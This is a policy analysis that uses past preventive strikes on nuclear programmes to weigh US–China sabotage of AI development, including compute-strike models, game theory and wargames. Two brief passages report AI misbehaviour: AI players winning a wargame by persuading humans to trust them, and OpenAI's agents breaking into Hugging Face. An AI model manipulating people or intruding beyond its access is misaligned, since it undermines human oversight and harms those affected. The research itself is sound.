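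In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way, including the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s. He also describes at least nine pairs of states in which one considered an attack before 2000 but never carried it out. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

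The finding about retaliation probably doesn't apply to the United States and China, because none of the targets in the data could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also writes that Washington refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that India worried about condemnation. Fear of the consequences evidently helped stop some governments, even if the data show no general pattern.

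Every state without nuclear weapons whose facilities came under attack was a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, built or considered building a bomb. Fuhrmann argues that elected leaders seem less threatening because they face more constraints. But Britain, France and Australia were also allies of the United States, which had little reason to attack them. Congressional oversight would hardly reassure Chinese leaders about American superintelligence.

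The gap in power between two states may matter more. *Unfair fights* uses a formal model and finds that preventive conflict becomes more likely when the two sides start out very unequal, and that a rising state's approach to parity is less dangerous than scholars have long thought. If so, a Chinese programme only months behind America's is less likely to provoke an attack than a much weaker state's would be.

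The statistical study ends in 2000. Doreen Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* compiles a small set of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023, including covert ones, and finds that such attacks have become more common. Assassination was the most frequent method, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyber weapons. Delaney's ladder for AI, by contrast, treats the assassination of researchers as a severe step, well above quiet sabotage.

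### The Soviet bomb, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union wanted them. No state has had a better chance to keep a decisive weapon to itself by force.

Before the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, several people in the United States and Britain proposed using or threatening force to counter the danger of rivals' atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in a memorandum that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In 1947 a board that had evaluated the Bikini Atoll tests for the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that Congress redefine aggression to include preparing an atomic attack, so that a president could strike first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued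 that the West should threaten Moscow with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, wanted a showdown with the Soviets before they had the bomb.

The United States tried two other methods. In 1946 President Truman's administration proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The other method was a kind of export control. From 1944 the United States and Britain bought up as much of the world's known uranium as they could, and General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, hoped the shortage would hold the Soviets back for many years. Soviet geologists then found ore at home, and the Soviet Union got more from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

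The military objections to an attack were strong. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and it did not know where the main Soviet nuclear plants were. Soviet troops could have responded by overrunning western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a full atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop a Soviet advance to the west.

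American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the next month, having copied an American design their spies had stolen.

Many officials and much of the public also found the idea of starting a war repugnant. In 1950, when the navy secretary publicly suggested a war to compel peace, the administration disowned his speech, and the air force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week. Fuhrmann notes that some members of the American elite kept calling for preventive strikes during the 1950s.

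There is little sign that Truman ever came close to ordering an attack on the Soviet Union, and he did not reject one at any single meeting. Under the test in the previous section, an attack would have removed little of the risk, because the bombers could not find the plants, and it would have started another world war. Moscow could not have made a nuclear reply, so American restraint did not depend on fear of one.

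### The Chinese bomb, 1963–1964

The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. The fullest account, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), draws on declassified documents. According to a summary by the National Security Archive (2001), the Washington research institute that employed Burr and Richelson, the paper's main finding was that President Kennedy and his advisers considered both bombing and covert paramilitary operations.

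Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be prepared to act unless Beijing gave up its programme. The Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of options in April:

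- infiltration, sabotage or an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who governed Taiwan
- a naval blockade
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border
- conventional air strikes on nuclear plants
- a tactical nuclear weapon against a selected target

General Curtis LeMay, who was rarely cautious, wrote in his covering memo that it was "unrealistic to use overt military force". Even if China gave in and signed a test-ban treaty, it might not comply, and the United States risked retaliation and escalation if it acted alone. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China quickly gave in or a wider war followed.

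Kennedy sought help against China's nuclear programme from Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against it himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that a nuclear China would become "more restrained", and that the countries without such weapons shouted loudest.

The administration then turned to Taiwan. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, proposed sending commandos with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, deep inland, without being shot down. After the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, he wanted plans based on more than hope. A joint group began to study raids anyway. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so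 many flights that they suggested considering a nuclear attack on the same plants.

#### The case against

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, raised the most thorough objections. In a study circulated in October 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China with nuclear weapons but China could not reach the United States, so Beijing would probably reserve its bombs for deterring an attack on its own territory. One of Bundy's staff concluded that, if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

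In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought preventing a Chinese bomb would give India less reason to build its own and might keep Japan from building one. But American intelligence might not have found all the targets, and destroying the known ones would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and other countries would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack. Johnson thought a covert attack was the most politically feasible option, provided the United States could deny responsibility, but he preferred to keep even that in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour.

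Bundy was unhappy with a summary of Johnson's views, which he thought played down the political effects of a Chinese bomb. In September his brother William, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech. Such a hint would have been the kind of open threat that MAIM predicts. Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, frighten the rest of the world and give Beijing an excuse for building the bomb.

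On September 15, 1964, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the secretaries of state and defence and the head of the CIA agreed that it would be better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, or of acting jointly with the Soviets. President Lyndon Johnson approved their position the same day. Ten days later Bundy again approached the Soviet ambassador, who took it for granted that China would have the bomb. China tested one on October 16.

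Burr and Richelson give three reasons for the president's decision: he wanted above all to avoid a war with China, he was running for election as the candidate of peace, and Moscow would not help. They cannot show how much Robert Johnson's work influenced the president, although at least one summary of it reached his desk. The administration later tried to slow China's programme with trade controls, as Washington has done with China's AI development since 2022.

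#### What American intelligence missed

The CIA expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought a plant at Baotou contained the reactor that would supply it. The Baotou plant actually made nuclear fuel materials. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which American analysts believed was behind schedule but which had produced suitable uranium by January 1964. In late August, seven weeks before China's first test, the CIA still judged that a test would not come before the end of the year.

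A successful commando raid on Baotou would have missed the plant that mattered. Washington made this mistake despite having spy planes, satellites and large buildings to photograph. Spies have less to photograph in AI research, so a government planning to sabotage a rival's project could make a worse mistake.

#### The Soviet threat of 1969

Moscow later changed its mind about the Chinese bomb. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear plants and asked American diplomats how Washington would react. By then China had been testing nuclear weapons for nearly five years. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to prepare for war and agree to border talks. The threat may therefore have helped Moscow in the border dispute, but China continued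 its nuclear weapons programme.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel has gone further than the United States did with China. It began worrying about Iraq's nuclear programme in the mid-1970s, when France agreed to supply a research reactor known as Osiraq. Israel tried diplomacy with France, and in 1977 it proposed joint strikes to Iran, which declined. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up parts for the reactor in a warehouse in southern France, an operation widely attributed to Israel. Iranian jets slightly damaged Osiraq in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, 1981.

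Fuhrmann reports that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was officially civilian, and international inspectors monitored it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein would otherwise build several bombs and bring about another Holocaust. He went ahead even though some of his intelligence chiefs wanted to call the raid off.

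Whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked is still disputed. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. But the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's programme and may have hastened it. Iraq went on to build a much larger secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can have this effect, driving a programme into secrecy and leaving the outside world feeling safer than it should.

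Syria is a better example of a successful attack. In 2007 Israel found that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush declined. He wrote in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but that he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Israel bombed the reactor that September. Syria bulldozed the site and kept quiet, and few governments complained. There is no public evidence that Syria tried again.

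The outcomes probably differed because Iraq still had its scientists, plenty of money and a stronger wish for a bomb, while Syria had depended on foreigners for a single reactor. The Chinese and American AI industries are much more like Iraq's programme, because they have many thousands of engineers who would still know how to train a model after a data centre had burned down.

### Stuxnet

The best-known case of cyber sabotage is the Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin very fast to separate the useful kind of uranium. The computers controlling them were not connected to the internet, so the worm spread through USB drives and the networks of Iranian contractors.

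An early version of the Stuxnet malware closed valves to raise the pressure inside Iran's centrifuges while showing the operators a recording of normal readings. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed, which put destructive stress on the rotors. The machines failed at irregular intervals, and Iranian engineers seem to have spent months looking for faults in their own equipment.

By most estimates, Stuxnet forced Iran to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. American officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, but outside analysts doubted this because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Stuxnet shows that a state can sabotage a closely guarded facility for years without starting a war. Iran responded, though, by building up its own hacking forces, and American officials blamed it for attacks on American banks that began in 2011.

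The United States tried a similar attack on North Korea in about 2010 but reportedly failed to reach the key computers. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons by then. The United States was therefore willing to try covert sabotage against a country that might have answered an air strike with a nuclear weapon, although North Korea could not then reliably hit the American mainland.

### Iran since June 2025

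Covert methods did not end Iran's enrichment programme, and on June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing the country. The United States joined, and over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The first American estimates of how long the attacks had delayed the programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked intelligence assessment, to about two years, from the Pentagon.

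Seventeen months later there is still no reliable figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which used to inspect Iranian sites almost every day, can now visit only the Bushehr power station. Before the strikes, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that a bomb requires. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan, but said in a report of November 13, 2026, that it could not verify the stockpile's location or condition.

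On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began before they could. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the agency still does not know exactly where the facility is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

The strikes on Iran probably set back its ability to enrich uranium considerably, since large plants take years to rebuild. They may have set back a small secret effort much less, because it could start with material that Iran had already enriched. Iran has not tested a weapon, but that does not prove the strikes caused a delay, because American intelligence had said before the strikes that Iran was not building one.

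The attackers went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and President Trump has repeatedly said that the aim was to stop Iran from making a nuclear weapon. The second war damaged more nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). The war also led to the Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

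Sabotage can become more dangerous over time, as it did in Iran. Cyberattacks and assassinations delayed the country's nuclear programme somewhat, but each attack gave Iran reasons to hide and protect what remained, and the attackers eventually turned to bombing. After that, inspectors could no longer see much of what they had seen before, so the attackers knew less about the programme.

### How long covert operations stayed secret

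States often hide these operations or decline to confirm them. The table lists dates for the better-documented cases, including the planning against China, which never led to an attack.

| Operation | Date | Became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American planning against China's programme | 1963 | 1988, in a historian's article | 25 years |
| CIA plan to pass Iran flawed designs for a bomb component | 2000 | January 2006, in a journalist's book | About 6 years |
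| Israeli bombing of Syria's reactor | September 2007 | April 2008, when Washington described the reactor; March 2018, when Israel admitted the raid | 7 months; 10½ years |
| Early version of Stuxnet | By November 2007 | February 2013, when a security company described it | More than 5 years |
| Later version of Stuxnet | June 2009 | June 2010, when a security company found the worm; June 2012, when the press described the American and Israeli operation | 1 year; 3 years |
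| Failed American cyberattack on North Korea | About 2010 | May 2015, in a press report | About 5 years |

Outsiders usually learn of a bombing quickly, even if the attacker says nothing, because it leaves wreckage. Syria reported an Israeli raid on the day it happened, though Israel took much longer to admit it. Cyberattacks and doctored designs typically stayed hidden for about five years. The real delays may well be longer, because the table cannot include operations that nobody has exposed.

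Plans can stay secret for decades. Anyone studying the public record in 1980 would have missed the discussions about China, which the historian Gordon Chang revealed in 1988. McGeorge Bundy then dismissed them as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but documents released later showed that there had been planning and that Bundy had led much of it.

### What the cases have in common

Israel and the United States bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, all of which were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. In the three cases between great powers (the United States against the Soviet Union and then China, and the Soviet Union against China), nobody attacked. This fits the view that states are less likely to attack when they expect more damaging retaliation, although Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find this effect in their data. North Korea is a partial exception, because the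 United States tried sabotage that it could deny.

Governments also regularly looked for a partner. Kennedy asked Moscow for help against China, and six years later Moscow sounded out Washington about the same target. In the 1970s the Soviet Union also asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. India approached Israel, Libya approached Iraq and the Soviet Union, and Olmert asked Bush. A partner can provide bases or aircraft and reduce the risk that another great power will take the victim's side. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious partner for an attack on the other's AI projects. Russia could in principle help either, but it has no evident reason to help Washington and might prefer to see both slowed.

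States also tended to know about a programme years before they attacked it. Israel tried to stop Osiraq for about five years before bombing it. Natanz became public in 2002, cyber sabotage was under way there by 2007, and the site was bombed in 2025. Israel acted faster in Syria because it discovered the reactor late and wanted to destroy it before it started operating. If an intelligence recursion took only a few months, governments would have about as little time as Israel had in Syria, but their target would be more like China's programme.

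These patterns rest on very few cases, and the cases are not independent. Israel carried out or reportedly took part in most of the famous peacetime attacks, so the record partly reflects the fears of one small country that believed a single bomb could destroy it. The United States and China are large enough to feel less exposed. Researchers also know only of the plans that archives or leaks have revealed, and Chinese archives on these subjects are mostly closed.

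The three great-power cases are too few to show that such attacks are unlikely. Even if each rivalry had a 50% chance of leading to an attack, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of the three did.

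## Simulations and games of AI sabotage

There are few historical cases and none involves AI, so researchers have turned to models and games. They can use models to estimate how much an attack would delay a rival, and games to put people in the position of leaders deciding whether to order one.

### How long a strike would delay a rival

In 2026 a researcher published a model of how much destroying AI chips would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. Critics and defenders of MAIM had mostly debated whether a government would dare to attack, and the researcher wanted to know what an attack would accomplish. People on both sides gave feedback on the model.

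The model combines a forecast of the world's AI compute with Epoch AI data on each country's share and how it is spread among data centres. The data on China is thin, so the researcher used other estimates that put its share at about 14%, and assumed this would fall to 9% as Washington curbed legal chip sales, smuggling and rentals. A model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then estimates how quickly algorithms improve depending on how many chips developers have for experiments.

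These inputs give a country's "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. An algorithm that needs half the computing to reach the same performance doubles effective compute. The researcher sets a target, such as the amount needed for superintelligence, and works out when the country would reach it undisturbed. The model then removes some of the country's chips and gives a new date, and the difference between the dates is the delay. The researcher varied four things:

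- the share of the country's compute that the attack destroys
- whether the attacker also hits the supply of new chips
- whether the attacker strikes once or keeps striking
- whether the defender afterwards gives its surviving chips to a single project

Attacks on the largest data centres alone cause little delay in the model, even if they destroy 90% of a country's compute, because so much new compute arrives each year. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, doubles its stock every year and needs 400 units for a dangerous model. It would normally get there in two years. If an attack destroys 90 units and the country keeps building on schedule, it will have 110 units after one year and 310 after two, and will pass 400 only about three and a half months late. Halting the supply of new chips for two years would delay it by two years. (This leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten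 both delays.)

In the model, attacks on chip supply cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacks on data centres alone. Combining the two adds little to the peak delay, but a combined attack remains useful until later. The longest delays come from an attacker who destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever the defender adds each month, which would amount to an open-ended war.

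The researcher estimates that an attack would cause an overall delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

The defender can also recover much of the lost time by pooling its chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for AI research. This nearly cancels out a combined attack on data centres and chip supply.

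Pooling can leave the leading company with more compute for research than it had before an attack. Suppose the company has 20% of the country's compute. In the model, such a company initially spends 37% of its compute on customers, which leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. If an attack destroys 80% of all the country's chips and the company gets nine-tenths of the rest, it has 18% of the original total for research. The researcher warns that if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it could frighten Washington into giving the leading laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

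### The timing problem

Attacks on chip supply have to come early to cause a long delay. In the example above, stopping new chips for two years would delay the country by two years if it had 100 of the 400 units it needed, but not at all if it already had all 400. In the model, these attacks lose most of their value around the time developers first have AI powerful enough to demonstrate the danger. By then most of the necessary chips are installed, and the attacker would have to strike the data centres.

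A government would therefore gain most from an attack when it had the least evidence that one was necessary. Its leaders would have to accept an immediate crisis with a nuclear power to prevent something that many of their advisers might think was impossible. American leaders decided to let China test a nuclear weapon in 1964, even though they knew what such a weapon could do.

Better evidence, even accurate reports from inside an American laboratory, might not persuade them either. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

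The timing problem also makes MAIM less likely to last. Barnett and Scher worry that a stand-off based on sabotage will be stable only while projects remain visible and vulnerable. If the model is right, a country's AI becomes harder to stop as it approaches superintelligence, so the threat of a strike weakens when the country's rivals need it most.

Export controls partly avoid this problem. Like an attack on chip factories, they reduce a rival's future supply of chips, but a government can impose them years in advance without having to prove that superintelligence is coming. This is a good reason for Washington to prefer them to force.

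### Why a Chinese strike looks harder

The researcher thinks that a strike large enough to matter would be very difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China. The United States has much more compute, so China would have more to destroy, and China's military is far less able than America's to fight at long range. Chinese developers also depend on Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, so an attack on America's chip supply would damage their own. The United States would probably retaliate in kind and leave China further behind than before.

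China is behind in AI, so it has more reason to attack than the United States does, but it is less able to. The United States expects to stay ahead without attacking. This could explain why neither has used force, even if both governments were very worried about the other's AI.

The difference in means matters less for cyberattacks, which can be launched from any distance, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions suggest that China can already reach some of the services American data centres rely on. China may also come to depend less on the shared supply of chips. Washington's November 2026 rule on rented chips and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 both push China in that direction and leave it with less to lose if that supply is disrupted.

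The researcher conservatively estimates that either attacker would have to hit several dozen sites. This is fewer than the hundreds of targets Mazarr considers out of reach without nuclear weapons, but far too many for a government to pass off as a limited warning.

### Which assumptions matter most

The delays are short only if the defender keeps building at the same pace after the attack. The researcher acknowledges that investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to pay for billion-dollar buildings that a foreign power had just shown it could destroy. The results therefore apply to a government that will spend whatever it takes to stay on schedule. In the example with 100 units, halving the pace of construction after the attack would increase the delay from three and a half months to nearly 14. Because the American boom relies on private money, assuming a steady pace probably makes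 strikes look less effective than they would be, at least at first.

The three-year limit on the delay from a late attack depends on two assumptions in the software model. The first is that AI systems are by then speeding up AI research, so algorithms keep improving rapidly on whatever chips survive. The second is that improvements found on small models work equally well on large ones. If either assumption is wrong, losing chips would cause a longer delay. An attacker who did not believe in an intelligence recursion would expect a longer delay, but would also have less reason to attack.

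Pooling would be harder in practice than in the model, where it can happen in the same month as the attack. The surviving chips would belong to many companies and sit in buildings that were not designed to work together, and hospitals and banks would be among the customers using them. A country might also have pooled its chips before the attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that China will concentrate its compute in clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one laboratory can keep up with the Americans. If China had already done this, it would have little left to pool after an attack. But the paper also predicts that Beijing will hide its strengths and weaknesses, which would make an attack harder to plan.

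The model covers only computing power. It leaves out other ways to slow a developer, such as cutting its electricity, driving away its engineers or corrupting its models, any of which could add to the delay. It also leaves out how a country might react politically to an attack. The country might put far more money into AI, or its leaders might decide that the race was not worth a war. The real strikes on data centres in 2026 do not show which would happen, because none hit a country close to the lead in AI.

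The figures in years are therefore rough. The more reliable result is that a single strike might delay a determined country but would not stop it permanently, just as Israel's 1981 raid did not end Iraq's nuclear program.

### Would two years be worth having?

A two-year delay is long compared with the United States' lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the United States ten times as much compute as China and equates this with a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI compared actual models and found a gap of about seven months. With a seven-month gap, an American attack that delayed China by two years would extend the US lead to 31 months, while a Chinese attack that delayed the United States by two years would put China 17 months ahead if China's own work was unaffected.

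But the victim would probably strike back. If both countries lost two years, the gap would be the same as before, and the attacker would have risked nuclear war for nothing. A government that fears AI more than it fears its rival might welcome a two-year delay on both sides, though, because researchers would have more time to learn how to control AI.

The model's author doubts that they would use the time well. A country whose data centres had just burned would move its research into hardened, secret sites under military control, and work first on capabilities that could remove the threat. It would also be less likely to treat its attacker generously if it won. This seems right, and it is a strong argument against attacking for the sake of safety, because safety depends on outsiders being able to see what developers are doing.

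The delay would be worth more if governments used it to negotiate. Barnett and Scher ask what might turn a stand-off based on sabotage into an international agreement with verification, and the modeller suggests that China could use the threat of strikes to win concessions on inspection. A nuclear-armed country with no AI industry might even threaten both leaders to gain time for talks. It would have no data centres to lose, but retaliation could still devastate the country.

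### Sabotage as a game between two governments

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine what the two governments would do if each pursued its own interests. The paper begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet both sides choose sabotage.

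The table shows how this can happen, using made-up payoffs. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **United States sabotages** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China refrains from sabotage, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by sabotaging and 4 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by refraining. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 2, although each would get 4 if both refrained.

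As far as public evidence shows, the two governments have not behaved this way. One possible reason is retaliation. Suppose each government expects retaliation to cut its payoff for sabotaging a peaceful rival from 5 to 3. Each now does better to refrain if the other refrains (4 against 3), but still does better to sabotage if the other does (2 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that using nuclear weapons has this structure, even though building them can be a prisoner's dilemma.

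A stag hunt can explain years of restraint, but only while the two sides trust each other enough. With these payoffs, each government should refrain if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to refrain. A chip fault that looked like sabotage could push that estimate below 50%, and a government might then attack because it believed the other side had already attacked.

Root's later models add repeated rounds of play, pre-emptive strikes and the possibility that AGI produces "wonder weapons". Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because in standard theory repetition helps players cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, a government that breaks a truce gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so it should keep the truce if it cares enough about the future. But if a breakthrough could end the contest, and there were more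 than a two-thirds chance that the current round would be the last, the government would do better to break the truce. This may partly explain why repetition does not help in Root's model.

Root does find that the two countries can cooperate when the models include dangers that build up over time and threaten both of them, such as misuse, AI escaping human control or dangerous systems spreading to others. These shared dangers make winning less valuable, so the two governments have more reason to work together to keep the technology from spreading.

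Other models seem to disagree with Root because they address whether to race to develop AI rather than whether to sabotage a rival. RAND has also published a model in which each state decides whether to speed up AGI development, weighing the advantage of being first against the risks of an uncontrolled system, new weapons or war. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. But a state can race without sabotaging its rival, and this is roughly what both countries have done, with neither the restraint that Martin and Kelly recommend nor the sabotage in Root's opening model.

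All these results depend on the payoffs, which nobody has measured. In the example above, sabotage was certain until a single change to the assumed harm from retaliation made peace possible.

### Games with human players

Breakwater, a game from RAND, is the exercise that deals most directly with this subject. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes a contest in which either country might attack parts of the other's AI industry, to secure its own lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first. These attacks could include cyberattacks, military force and other measures outside normal peacetime statecraft. RAND is studying what conditions lead to such moves, and how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks players will take. It describes its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are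 not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

An earlier RAND exercise does suggest one trigger, the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, asked participants to advise the American government during an AI crisis, with a simulated national security adviser leading the discussion. Those who held this belief wanted a more aggressive response. All the participants faced the same crisis, so their beliefs about AI probably made the difference. This fits the theory that states attack when they expect a rival's lead to be permanent.

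Open attacks did occur in an exercise run by the AI Futures Project, whose scenario began about nine months before superintelligence. The Chinese government in this game was competent, feared losing control of AI and would not accept American dominance. At one point non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan even more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the world's remaining compute. The AI systems won, having persuaded many of the human players to trust their advice.

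China was weak throughout that game, with little to offer a United States that was ahead and unwilling to stop. One organiser later thought that China should have been bolder, and wanted to see whether pushing for a deal early would work better. In another version, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. China was weak there too, because even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support China's counterproposal.

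Milder measures can also have dangerous effects in these games. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation set in 2026 in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In reality, the US government spent much of 2026 approving chip sales that the Chinese government was reluctant to accept.

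The board game Intelligence Rising has produced a wider range of outcomes. Players often reach international agreements that then come under strain. Its designers have found that cybersecurity and unexpected crises can change the course of a game. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that who holds power in the United States is among the biggest variables. A forecast that treats Washington as a single player with fixed interests could therefore be badly wrong after an election.

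Some games assume sabotage and study the response. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players acted as American policymakers while a fictional China exploited public anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. RAND ran this scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. The organisers scripted the attacks, so the games cannot show how often a government would choose them. The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack quickly enough to respond, and found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate.

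Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found a related problem in four runs of another simulated crisis. Players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and those responses were incompatible. If real governments had the same problem, a careful attacker might expect to avoid retaliation, which would make covert sabotage more attractive. But an innocent country might also be blamed.

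These exercises are too few and too different from one another to estimate how often sabotage would occur. The missile strikes in the AI Futures game came very late, when everyone knew that superintelligence was months away. That is consistent with the timing problem, since the players had the evidence that real leaders lack, but it is only one game.

### What players can reveal about leaders

Most of these games remove the doubt about AGI that may be holding real governments back. Because a game lasts only a few hours, the organiser has to tell the players that AGI is coming or has arrived, and they accept this so that the game can go ahead. Real leaders would hear conflicting advice for years. The games therefore offer some evidence of what people might do once they were convinced, but much less evidence of whether leaders will become convinced.

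Players also risk nothing, so they may attack just to see what happens. Even the former officials who took part in RAND's games may behave differently than they would in a real crisis, where people could die. Players representing China also have to guess how a small, secretive group in Beijing would decide.

Researchers can run many more games with language models as players, but this creates other problems. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which three leading models played out nuclear crises against each other. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises, so how often these models escalate is a poor guide to what governments do.

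Comparing groups within a game is more useful than counting attacks. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a set of games in 2023 in which experienced players received different information about a rival's AI, and compares how they handled a crisis. If only the information differed and one group was more aggressive, the information is the likely cause, even if both groups were bolder than real leaders would be. A similar design could test whether a belief in sudden AI progress makes people more willing to sabotage a rival.

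*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, lists the conditions for a valid game. The sponsor's aims must suit a game and shape its design, the players must follow that design, the reporting must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the result. The list does not include correctly predicting later events, so a valid game can still be wrong about whether Washington or Beijing would attack.

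The difficulty of working out who is responsible seems more likely to carry over to real life than the players' willingness to attack. It comes from missing information, which would hinder real officials as much as players. The same difficulty arose in a real case when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

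## What American and Chinese officials and advisers say

Whether a statement amounts to a government threat depends on who makes it. Laws and official strategies commit a government until someone changes them, and a president speaks for the government. Journalists at state-owned newspapers and analysts at think tanks neither commit a government nor speak for it, although they may know what officials are thinking, and some will later hold office.

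### American law and strategy

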